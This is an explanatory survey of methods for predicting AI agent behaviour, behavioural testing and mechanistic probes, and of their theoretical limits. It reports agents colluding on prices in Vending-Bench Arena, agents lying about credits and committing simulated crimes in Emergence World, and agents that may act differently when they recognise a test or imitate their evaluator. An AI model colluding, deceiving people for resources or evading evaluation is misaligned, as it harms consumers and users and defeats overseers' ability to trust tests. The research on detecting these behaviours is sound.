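# Observing AI Agents in Simulated Multi-Agent Environments versus Analysing Their Internal Mechanisms

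## The two approaches and what they try to predict

People who deploy an AI system want to know beforehand how it will behave. Researchers have two main ways of finding out. In behavioural observation, they place the system in chosen situations, often with other AI systems, and record what it says and does. In mechanistic analysis, they examine the numbers the system computes internally while it works.

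Both approaches study language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Companies now let these models send emails, place orders and set prices, so wrongly predicting what a model will do can lead to a lost payment or a broken law, not just a poor answer.

### Agents and multi-agent environments

An agent is a language model with tools and memory that let it take a series of actions. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the usual design as a model running in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow, which determines what happens next and when to stop. For example, an agent that does the purchasing for a vending-machine business might check the stock, email a supplier, pay the invoice and save a note about the delivery date. The paper writes the whole run, or trajectory, as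 (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each *a* is a step the agent took and each *o* is what came back, such as a bank balance or a reply. Many current models also write out reasoning before they act. Reading that reasoning counts as behavioural observation because it is text the model produced, even though it can look like a view of the model's internal workings.

In a multi-agent environment, several agents act and affect one another. One example is Vending-Bench Arena, which the company Andon Labs maintains. Typically, four agents each run a vending business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, buys stock, sets prices and can see what its rivals charge. The agents can email one another and transfer money or goods. The environment is simulated because the customers and money are not real, but an agent that cuts its prices draws customers away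 from the others.

### Weights, activations, probes and steering

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the model reads. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a given text. A purchasing agent that reads "3 cans left" and later "300 cans left" uses the same weights both times, but its activations differ, and some part of that difference explains why it reorders only the first time.

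Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic analysis, that activations can be studied because they are sums that an analyst can separate into parts. In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, each layer reads a shared list of numbers and adds its own result to it. The list at any layer therefore equals the starting representation of the text plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

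Neurons, the smallest units of the network, often respond to several unrelated concepts, so analysts look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. If concepts combine linearly, the activations h(x) for a text x are roughly Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction for concept i and αᵢ is its strength in that text. Researchers have found such a direction for refusing a request. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts.

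A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording in agents' reports to users. They replayed the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained each probe on activations from that model's layer 27. Because these activations come from a model reading the transcript rather than from the agent that wrote it, the probes pick up how a reader represents a misleading report. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it.

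Steering can test that by changing the activations while the model runs. Pushing them along the refusal direction makes the model more likely to decline a request, and pushing them the opposite way makes it less likely.

### Will a purchasing agent collude with a rival's agent?

Suppose a company gives an agent control of its purchasing and pricing, and a competitor does the same. An observer could put both agents in a simulated market and record everything they write and do. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, using 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena and 13 models. Their data contained 2,583 emails between agents, the simulator's log of prices, balances and transfers, and the summaries of the models' reasoning returned with each call.

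An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a rival about "coordinating pricing to keep margins healthy for everyone" and proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Li and colleagues count this as collusion. They treat an offer to pool orders so that both firms meet a supplier's minimum as neutral, and they never flag an agent for independently changing its own prices.

A language model sorted the emails under these rules, and ordinary code checked factual claims against the log. The pipeline labelled 12.6% of emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 21% of those, or about 70 emails, involved collusion. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion.

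An analyst of activations would instead record thousands of numbers per agent for each fragment of text, which a probe reduces to a score. Collusion takes at least two parties, so *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) combines the agents' scores into one for the group. For four vending businesses, the analyst might see two high scores and two low ones, perhaps with nothing suspicious in the emails. The analyst could not do this with the models in the Arena runs because their developers sell access without providing the activations.

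The analyst can also intervene. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices against each other. Each unit cost $1. The competitive price was $1.473, and the price a monopolist would choose was $1.925. The researchers measured collusion by profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

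Profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under full collusion. Agents instructed simply to maximise profit averaged 0.44. The researchers then simulated many short continuations from each point in the recorded games to find the 50 steps that had moved play most towards collusion and the 50 that had moved it most towards competition. They built a steering direction from the reasoning at those steps and added it to the activations at layer 18. Steering towards competition lowered profit gain to 0.013, and steering towards collusion raised it to 0.781.

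Another language model read the agents' written reasoning and estimated the chance of collusion at 32–34% whichever way the researchers steered. Seven different judges did no better at tracking the change. Part of that mismatch may be an artefact, since the researchers pushed the activations from outside and the agents had no particular reason to mention it in their written reasoning. But the problem also appears without steering in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026). In three-firm markets, GPT-5's written reasoning matched the causes of its behaviour more closely than any other model's, yet the model still kept prices above the competitive level.

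*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues from the steering result that if written reasoning cannot reveal collusion, regulators should certify agents on how they behave in representative markets. The same result could also be used to argue for the opposite approach, analysing agents' internal mechanisms.

### What a prediction can be about

"Will it collude?" can mean whether an agent will ever collude, among other things. A single clear case in a simulation shows that the agent can collude, but finding no cases does not show that it never will.

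A prediction may be about how often an agent behaves in a given way, which is its propensity. The measured rate depends on the method of measurement as well as the agent. Li and colleagues first found that 12.6% of emails were misaligned. When they repeated the whole analysis with judges from two other model families, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%. These figures are fairly close, though all three judges used the same rulebook.

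A company may care more about the conditions under which agents misbehave. In the Arena, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the same counterparty had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. The association with low stock was weaker under the replacement judges. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 36% above the competitive benchmark with three similar agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. A price forecast that leaves out the number of competitors would be of little use.

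Finally, a developer replacing one model with another wants to know whether the behaviour will become more or less common. Misalignment rates in the Arena ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and they varied over four times as much between versions from one developer as between developers. Some models sent very few emails, one of them only 21, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Even so, a good record for last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall can also be easier than predicting the rate itself, because a simulation that doubles every rate would still put two versions in the right order.

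### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the thing the researchers changed caused the difference they saw. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, protect it by cloning a running market, forcing one agent in the clone to cut its price, and giving both copies the same random draws. If both firms charge 1.81 and the clone's agent drops to 1.63, any later difference between the copies should come from that cut. In pairs run with no cut, the two copies agreed in 94–98% of calls on the researchers' own servers but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's commercial interface, which makes comparisons run through that interface noisier.

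A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is named after. Many studies infer collusion from high prices or profits. Tran and Yu object that a cartel holds only if its members punish cheating, and high prices can arise without anyone doing so. They trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. Paired with copies of themselves, both models earned about the same cartel-level profits, so a profit index would give them the same label. When the researchers forced a price cut, the first model ignored it and the second matched it in full, although only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced real enforcement.

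The evidence on collusion is weakest in external validity, which is how far a result holds in another setting, in this case deployment. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that most findings on collusion and similar market conduct come from simulated markets and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live one. Sceptics add that real markets have uncertain demand, unequal costs and regulators, which could make collusion harder. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets also have steady competitors and predictable seasons, which make collusion easier, so simple simulations probably understate it. That seems too confident. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, sustained coordination stopped altogether when language-model agents competed against an older type of learning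 algorithm. Real markets may well contain such mixtures, so simulations could also overstate collusion.

The same test applies to probes. Rose and colleagues trained probes on agents instructed to collude, and the probes transferred only partially to agents that had started colluding without instructions.

### Scoring a detector

Whether a detector reads emails or activations, it gives each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. AUROC, which doesn't depend on this threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate measures performance at a single threshold. For example, recall at 1% false alarms is the share of real cases caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of innocent cases raise an alarm.

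A detector can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 could catch only 19% of real cases at a 1% false alarm rate, and 57% at 2%. This can happen when a few innocent cases get extremely high scores. They barely affect the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of real and innocent cases, but keeping false alarms that low then requires a threshold above the scores of most real cases.

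Rare behaviour makes this worse. Suppose the imagined probe screens 1,000 emails, of which 26 are collusive, about the rate in the Arena. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would catch about 5 of the 26 and flag about 10 innocent emails. At 2%, it would catch about 15 and flag 19 or 20 innocent ones.

### The case for behavioural tests

Researchers who study animals and minds have faced a similar choice of methods. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops over a lifetime, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For a pricing agent, these might be earning a profit, matching the rival's last price, and the activations that do the matching.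 *Machine behaviour* (2019), by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, applied Tinbergen's scheme to AI and proposed studying machines as ethologists study animals: individually, in groups, and alongside people. This tradition is compatible with studying a machine's internals, since mechanism is one of Tinbergen's four questions.

In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) apply this tradition to AI agents. They define behaviour as patterns of action that arise between an agent and its environment, and they mainly criticise grading agents on success alone. Two shopping agents may lead to the same number of purchases, and so get the same score, even though one recommends whatever is highly rated and the other works out what the customer wants. If a researcher changes the ratings but not the customer's preferences, only the first agent's recommendations should change.

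Let π be an agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), M(π) its success score and φ(π) the property of interest. The score fails to identify the property if two policies have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B). A behavioural test should add a measurement B, taken from trajectories, that differs whenever φ differs, though there is no guarantee that anyone can find one. Altered ratings may be enough for the shopping agent, but finding a suitable B is much harder for an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

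Cherep and colleagues regard mechanistic analysis as complementary to behavioural testing. They argue that it can support strong causal claims about a system, but that those claims are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across environments. They would use behavioural tests to find a pattern and mechanistic analysis to learn how the model implements it.

Comparing behaviour across studies also requires a common vocabulary. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built one from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers, with 10 broad actions such as planning and retrieval, 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. Two of the researchers independently coded 20 new sentences and agreed well on the broad actions (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on the subactions (0.72). Under this scheme, executing made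 up 29.5% of one programming agent's recorded behaviour and 17.3% of another's. The agents worked on different samples of problems, which may explain part of the gap. These profiles describe what the agents did, but they don't test whether that helps to predict what the agents will do.

### The case for looking inside

Barez and colleagues argue that two models can give identical outputs even when one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Outputs alone therefore cannot show which model will be reliable in use. They consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for finding intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal, checking that a capability is absent, and providing guarantees that must cover untested situations.

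Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. The translation is acceptable, so scoring the output reveals no problem, but a user might want to know whether the word "doctor" drove the choice. If an analyst finds a neuron that drives the choice, but every doctor in the data is a man, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The analyst can only tell which by testing sentences with a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor. Mechanistic analysis therefore needs well-chosen situations, just as behavioural testing does. Lee and colleagues accept this and ask that claims about internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say many current claims don't meet this standard.

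Observing behaviour can show why an agent acts as it does, if "why" refers to its strategy. Tran and Yu did not examine either model's internals, but they could still distinguish an agent that punishes cheating from one that does not. Their method does not show how the model computes its response, or whether it would respond in the same way in markets they did not test.

The choice also depends on the resources and access each method requires. Upreti and colleagues rate mechanistic analysis as the most informative method for explaining why a behaviour occurs, but also the hardest to scale. Controlled changes to a task isolate causes with fewer resources, but an agent's response to an artificial change may not match its behaviour in use. Monitoring deployed agents catches gradual changes in behaviour and rare failures, but it seldom reveals their causes, and the agents are already dealing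 with real customers when these problems are found.

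## Theory: what behaviour alone can and cannot determine

Tran and Yu could distinguish an agent that punishes price cuts from one that ignores them, but only in the markets they ran. A company also needs to know what its agent will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour in one environment may only partly determine its choices in a changed one, even when the agent is competent and the observer has unlimited data.

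### World models, grounding and predictability

Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent chooses as if it had a world model, whether or not its weights store one. They represent the world model as a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a formula that computes each variable from others and from hidden background factors, and a probability for each value of those factors. A pricing agent's world model might contain its own price, its rival's price and its profit, with customers' tastes as a hidden factor. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected value of its utility Y, which ranges from 0 to 1.

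An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d open to it, its world model assigns the observed variables V the same probabilities as the real environment does. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V), where the hat marks the agent's beliefs. A grounded agent knows how likely each outcome of its decisions is, but it may not know what causes those outcomes, which matters once something in the environment changes.

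The simplest change sets some variables Z to fixed values z, regardless of what would normally determine them. An agent is weakly predictable under such a change if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best choice under any world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability. The observer starts from the outcomes in cases where Z already had the value z. For all other cases, the observer assumes the worst about one decision, d, and the best about another, d′. If d still comes out ahead, the agent will not choose d′. Write c for whatever the agent sees before deciding. For each decision d, let s_d = P_d(c, z) be the probability that c and z occur together, y_d = E_d[Y | c, z] the average outcome when they do, and u_d = 1 − P_d(z) the probability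 that Z takes some other value. The two estimates are:

low(d) = y_d · s_d / (s_d + u_d)

high(d′) = (y_d′ · s_d′ + u_d′) / (s_d′ + u_d′)

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if low(d) > high(d′) for some pair of decisions d and d′. If no pair meets this condition, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that both fit the data but lead to different choices.

### A medical agent with two possible world models

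Their main example is an agent that picks one of two treatments. Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and Z is the patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. A hidden factor divides patients into five equally common types. Doctors now want to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The table gives Y for each type, calculated from the equations of the two world models, here called A and B.

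| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome, treatment 0 (A and B) | Usual outcome, treatment 1 (A and B) | A, pressure fixed at 1, treatment 0 | A, pressure fixed at 1, treatment 1 | B, pressure fixed at 1, treatment 0 | B, pressure fixed at 1, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
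| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Under normal conditions the two models make identical predictions. The expected outcome is 3/5 for treatment 1 and 2/5 for treatment 0, so an agent with either model prescribes treatment 1, and watching it treat more patients of the same kind would never show which model it has. Once the drug fixes blood pressure at 1, an agent with model A stays with treatment 1, because the expected outcome under that model is 4/5, compared with 1/5 for treatment 0. An agent with model B switches to treatment 0, because the expected outcome under that model is 4/5, compared with 2/5 for treatment 1.

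The models differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in the data. The agent sees nothing about the patient before choosing, so the formulas in Theorem 1 simplify. Patients who had a blood pressure of 1 and did well make up 2/5 of the total under treatment 1 and 1/5 under treatment 0. The data don't show whether the 3/5 who never had a blood pressure of 1 would do well with it. The agent's expected outcome with blood pressure fixed at 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, and the two differences in the theorem, 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, are both negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

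When the new condition is rare in the data, even a huge difference between the decisions isn't enough. Suppose one treatment always works and the other never does when blood pressure is 1, and that treatment doesn't affect blood pressure. The requirement then reduces to 2P(z) > 1, so more than half of the observed patients must have had that blood pressure. Supplier bankruptcies or price wars are unlikely to make up that large a share of a pricing agent's records.

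Observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges, and testing it on patients who take the second drug would settle this case. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no data will let the observer rule anything out.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real agents are neither perfectly grounded nor perfectly optimal. Bellot and colleagues relax both assumptions, and each change makes prediction harder. If the agent's probability for any event can be off by up to 0.1, the differences of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent ignores differences in utility smaller than some amount λ, low(d) − high(d′) has to exceed λ instead of 0. A language-model agent running a business unlike any in its training may not be grounded there at all. The negative result therefore doesn't depend on assuming unrealistically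 competent agents, since less competent agents are harder to predict.

The theorem is probably too pessimistic in counting every world model that fits the data, however contrived. If training favours some world models over others, an observer could often guess correctly where the theorem offers no guarantee. Bellot and colleagues find that knowing even part of the causal structure narrows the ranges. How strongly training favours simple world models in language-model agents is an empirical question.

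### Different goals, same behaviour

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical agent that pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure is good. The differences are then at least −0.64 and −0.82. If the relation between the two goals is unknown, the differences can be as low as −1, so the data give no information.

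Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this covers only substitute goals that stay correlated with the real one after the environment changes. Two of them, Richens and Everitt, also worked on the original theorem. The paper studies goals that lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later. In its example, developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels, which are always right. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers until the agent meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

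Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favour some agents that do well in training over others, it may produce the one that imitates the evaluator, even with perfect feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up imitating the evaluator. Actual training methods may favour some of these agents over others, so the result shows that there is a risk but not how large it is.

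Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no finite test can separate two agents that act identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere. This is close to true by definition, because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. A second result is more useful. It limits how far behaviour in tests and in deployment can differ:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

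V is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any action. I(Z; R) is the information that the agent's observations Z carry about which setting it is in, assuming each is equally likely. If the observations carry 0.005 nats of information, out of a possible 0.69, no action's probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points between the settings. If they fully reveal the setting, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. A more realistic simulation therefore gives a stronger guarantee. But the observations include everything the agent reads, so a simulation with the wrong products or customers weakens the guarantee even if the agent never suspects a test.

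### What a competent agent's choices reveal

Some of the same researchers also proved a more encouraging result in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). If an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. The observer does this by offering the agent two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues.

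Suppose a purchasing agent will ask a supplier for a discount nine times, with the same unknown chance of success each time. When offered a choice of goals, it aims for exactly six discounts rather than exactly five, and for exactly six rather than exactly seven. If the agent is choosing well, the chance of success must be between 0.6 and 0.7, so an estimate of 0.65 is off by at most 0.05. This example follows a procedure in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Richens and colleagues bound the error for imperfect agents by √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to an optimal agent. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and no failures, the error is at most 0.1.

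Richens and colleagues prove that this method reveals nothing about the environment of an agent that optimises only for the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the method to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, but randomness makes the estimates worse. Lu and colleagues prove that a suboptimal agent can't keep its failure rate below a fixed level across goals of every length, so its behaviour reveals its environment only in pieces. Their procedure can certify a piece only by checking it against the true probability.

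These methods don't contradict the medical example, because they recover what tends to follow each action, which Bellot and colleagues already give their observer. They generally don't recover whether blood pressure affects the outcome or the outcome affects blood pressure. To learn that, the observer has to see the agent succeed while the environment itself changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that if the observer knows the agent's utility and the agent chooses optimally under every such change, its choices reveal the full causal structure behind that utility. But an observer who had watched an agent under all those changes would have little left to predict.

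### No failures in n runs

Real tests also produce limited data. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is ln 20 (2.996), rounded up. The formula is the zero-failure case of an exact binomial bound that *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses to limit the error rate of AI judges. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3%. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that 2,996 independent samples give a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000. An agent that passed that many tests could still misbehave about ten times a day if it handled 10,000 orders a day.

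The rule applies only to independent runs, and agents that share a simulated world are not independent. Suppose 1,000 agents trade in one simulated market and none of them colludes. Counting each agent as a run gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of collusion. But the agents read one another's messages, respond to the same prices and may all run on the same model. If one proposal would have been enough to make them all collude, the whole market counts as a single run, and the bound is 95%. Ten separate markets of 100 agents each, again with no collusion, would count as ten runs and give a bound of 26%.

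Most cases fall in between. In Vending-Bench Arena, Li and colleagues found that agents were more likely to send a misaligned email to a counterparty that had recently sent one. This kind of dependence makes the simple count misleading. A common correction divides the number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents per world and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same world. With ten worlds of 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 agents are equivalent to about 92 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. The correction is rough for rare events, so counting worlds instead of agents is safer.

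Running more simulated worlds helps only with conditions that the simulator produces. Srivastava considers a model that behaves badly under some trigger, such as a self-driving car that drives badly in snow. The trigger has probability ε in tests and a higher probability δ in use, and it raises the average harm by L. Any method that estimates the harm in use from m test samples has an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for either this model or a safe one. If snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on half of a customer's trips, and L is 1, then after 1,000 tests the average error is at least 0.11 for one of the two models. This bound describes the worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary models contain such triggers.

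### What access to internals could add

In principle, a model's weights contain the information that a finite set of tests lacks. Apart from deliberate randomness, the weights determine the model's output for any input, including inputs that no tester has thought of. If two models give the same outputs in every test but would behave differently later, their weights must differ.

To predict the medical agent's behaviour, an analyst could look for the part of its activations that represents blood pressure, set it to 1 and see which treatment the agent picks. Giving the agent a realistic case of a patient on the second drug would be simpler, so access to internals is most useful when testers can't build a convincing case or don't know which case to build. Richens and colleagues add that a probe might find knowledge that an agent has but doesn't use, which their own method would miss.

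The information can be hard to extract from a network's internals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of how each one worked. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms fitted the same network. Analysing internals can therefore also leave more than one explanation possible, and two explanations that agree on the inputs an analyst has checked may disagree on new ones. Srivastava also describes a cryptographic trigger that would leave no recognisable pattern in the weights.

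Even with a good probe, estimating how common a trigger is in deployment requires data from outside the model. Srivastava's formula subtracts the probe's false-alarm rate from the share of inputs it flags, then divides the result by the probe's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. If a probe flags 3% of inputs, has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 80% of real cases, the estimate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. The calculation requires a sample of real deployment inputs and the probe's error rates on them, which a developer may not have before release.

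### What the weights leave out

The rate at which an agent misbehaves in use is Σ D(x)f(x) over all inputs x, where D(x) is how often the agent receives x and f(x) is the probability that it misbehaves when given x. The weights largely determine f but not D. As *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes, someone who can query f freely still can't work out this rate without access to D.

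With several agents, D depends on what the others do. Suppose a pricing agent never proposes collusion but accepts half the proposals it receives. If its rivals never propose collusion, the agent never colludes. If one in ten of the emails it receives contains a proposal, it agrees to collude in response to 5% of its emails, even though its weights are the same.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and instructions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes access to a model's weights and training data from access to its prompts, document stores, records of tool calls and the settings that coordinate its actions. An investigator can have either kind of access without the other. If a company removes the spending limit from a payment tool, a mistake that the tool used to block now loses money, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

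The main theoretical advantage of a simulation over studying a model alone is that it supplies an estimate of D, including how other agents react. But the estimate covers only situations that the simulated agents bring about together. More precisely, according to *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), a model of an agent derived from its interaction with one environment is well defined only for histories which that interaction can produce. If no simulated rival ever proposes a cartel, a record without collusion doesn't show how the agent would respond to such a proposal. A tester could put the proposal to the agent directly, with or without access to its weights, but would still not know how many real rivals will make one.

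## Open-ended simulations of agent societies

A tester who can't predict which situations an agent will meet can let other agents create them. In an open-ended simulation, researchers build a world, give each agent a role and leave the agents to run for days or weeks without a set task. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town this way, changing the model behind the agents from one copy to the next.

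The idea goes back to Smallville, a town of 25 "generative agents" that Stanford researchers built in 2023. Each agent stored what it observed, scored the memories by importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from them. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, the agents asked one another out on dates. Smallville was a test of whether agents could behave believably like people, while Emergence World is a study of how agents built on different models behave over a longer period.

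### How the town works

Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. They have more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. The town's weather matches New York's, and the agents can read live news and search the internet.

At the start of each turn, the software assembles a prompt that lists the time, who is nearby, and the agent's role, relationships, memories and remaining energy. The model replies with a tool call for an action, such as walking to the library or punching another agent. The simulator checks that the call is allowed at that place and time, then updates the world. It discards anything the model writes outside a tool call.

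Each agent has three kinds of memory: a timestamped record of events, a diary in which it summarises its experiences, and a list of its relationships with other agents. A fight on one day can therefore affect what an agent does a week later.

Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its work to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a reward. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. Any agent can propose a new law, a use of shared resources or the removal of another agent, and a proposal passes with 70% approval. A separate language model then carries it out.

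Four of the worlds each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. Akkil and colleagues chose these models for their low cost, so the results don't describe each developer's best model. The prompt tells each agent which model powers its "brain", so the worlds differ in the name given to the agents as well as in the model. An agent told it runs on Grok might act the way internet text describes Grok.

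### Survival, crimes and votes

The table combines the paper's results with crime totals from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web summary of the study. The numbers of proposals in the Gemini and GPT-5-mini worlds come from Gizmodo.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Voting | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | Full 15 days |
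| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, 55–85% of votes in favour | Full 15 days |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | About 55% of votes in favour | Full 15 days |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | A small number of proposals | About 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | About 7 days |

Moneywise reports 204 crimes in the Grok world, but 183 is the better figure because it comes from the company that holds the logs. Akkil and colleagues define a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson, which excludes failed attempts and threats.

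They don't apply the definition consistently. Their count of each agent's crimes in the mixed world adds up to 237, not 352, and it includes a threat. It lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, but a narrative elsewhere in the paper gives 56. A language model that classified every logged action flagged 600 violations in the same world, partly because it also counted lies, failed attempts and agents' mentions of earlier crimes. These totals are good enough to distinguish a world with no crimes from one with hundreds, but small differences mean little.

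The survival figures also depend partly on whether a model keeps up routine chores such as recharging. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) concludes from the released logs that the agents in the Grok world, all of whom died, appear to have died from lack of energy and not from the extreme violence there. Some still had credits that could have paid for a recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents also failed to do what they needed to survive.

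### The world without crimes had the most confirmed lies

Agents can deceive without using a special tool, so Akkil and colleagues looked for deception separately. The classifier flagged possible lies, and the researchers checked them against the record of credits and other logs. They confirmed 18 lies in the Claude world, 12 in the mixed world, 5 in the Gemini world and 4 in the Grok world. In a typical case, an agent told others it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, while the record showed it had credits to spend.

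The Claude world also ran almost four times as long as the Grok world, so both had about one confirmed lie a day. And a lie told to five agents counted as five. The ranking by dishonesty is therefore weak, but the audit does show that the absence of crimes didn't mean the agents were honest.

Of the classifier's 28 flags in the mixed world, 7 were wrong and 9 could not be checked. The classifier had marked some truthful reports of theft and arson as fabrications, so a study that relied on it alone would have wrongly counted some agents as liars.

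### The same models behaved differently in mixed company

Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok world, but only 0.4% in the mixed world. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% among themselves to 4.2% in the mixed world. GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed, from 0.4% to 0.5%, and Claude's went from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

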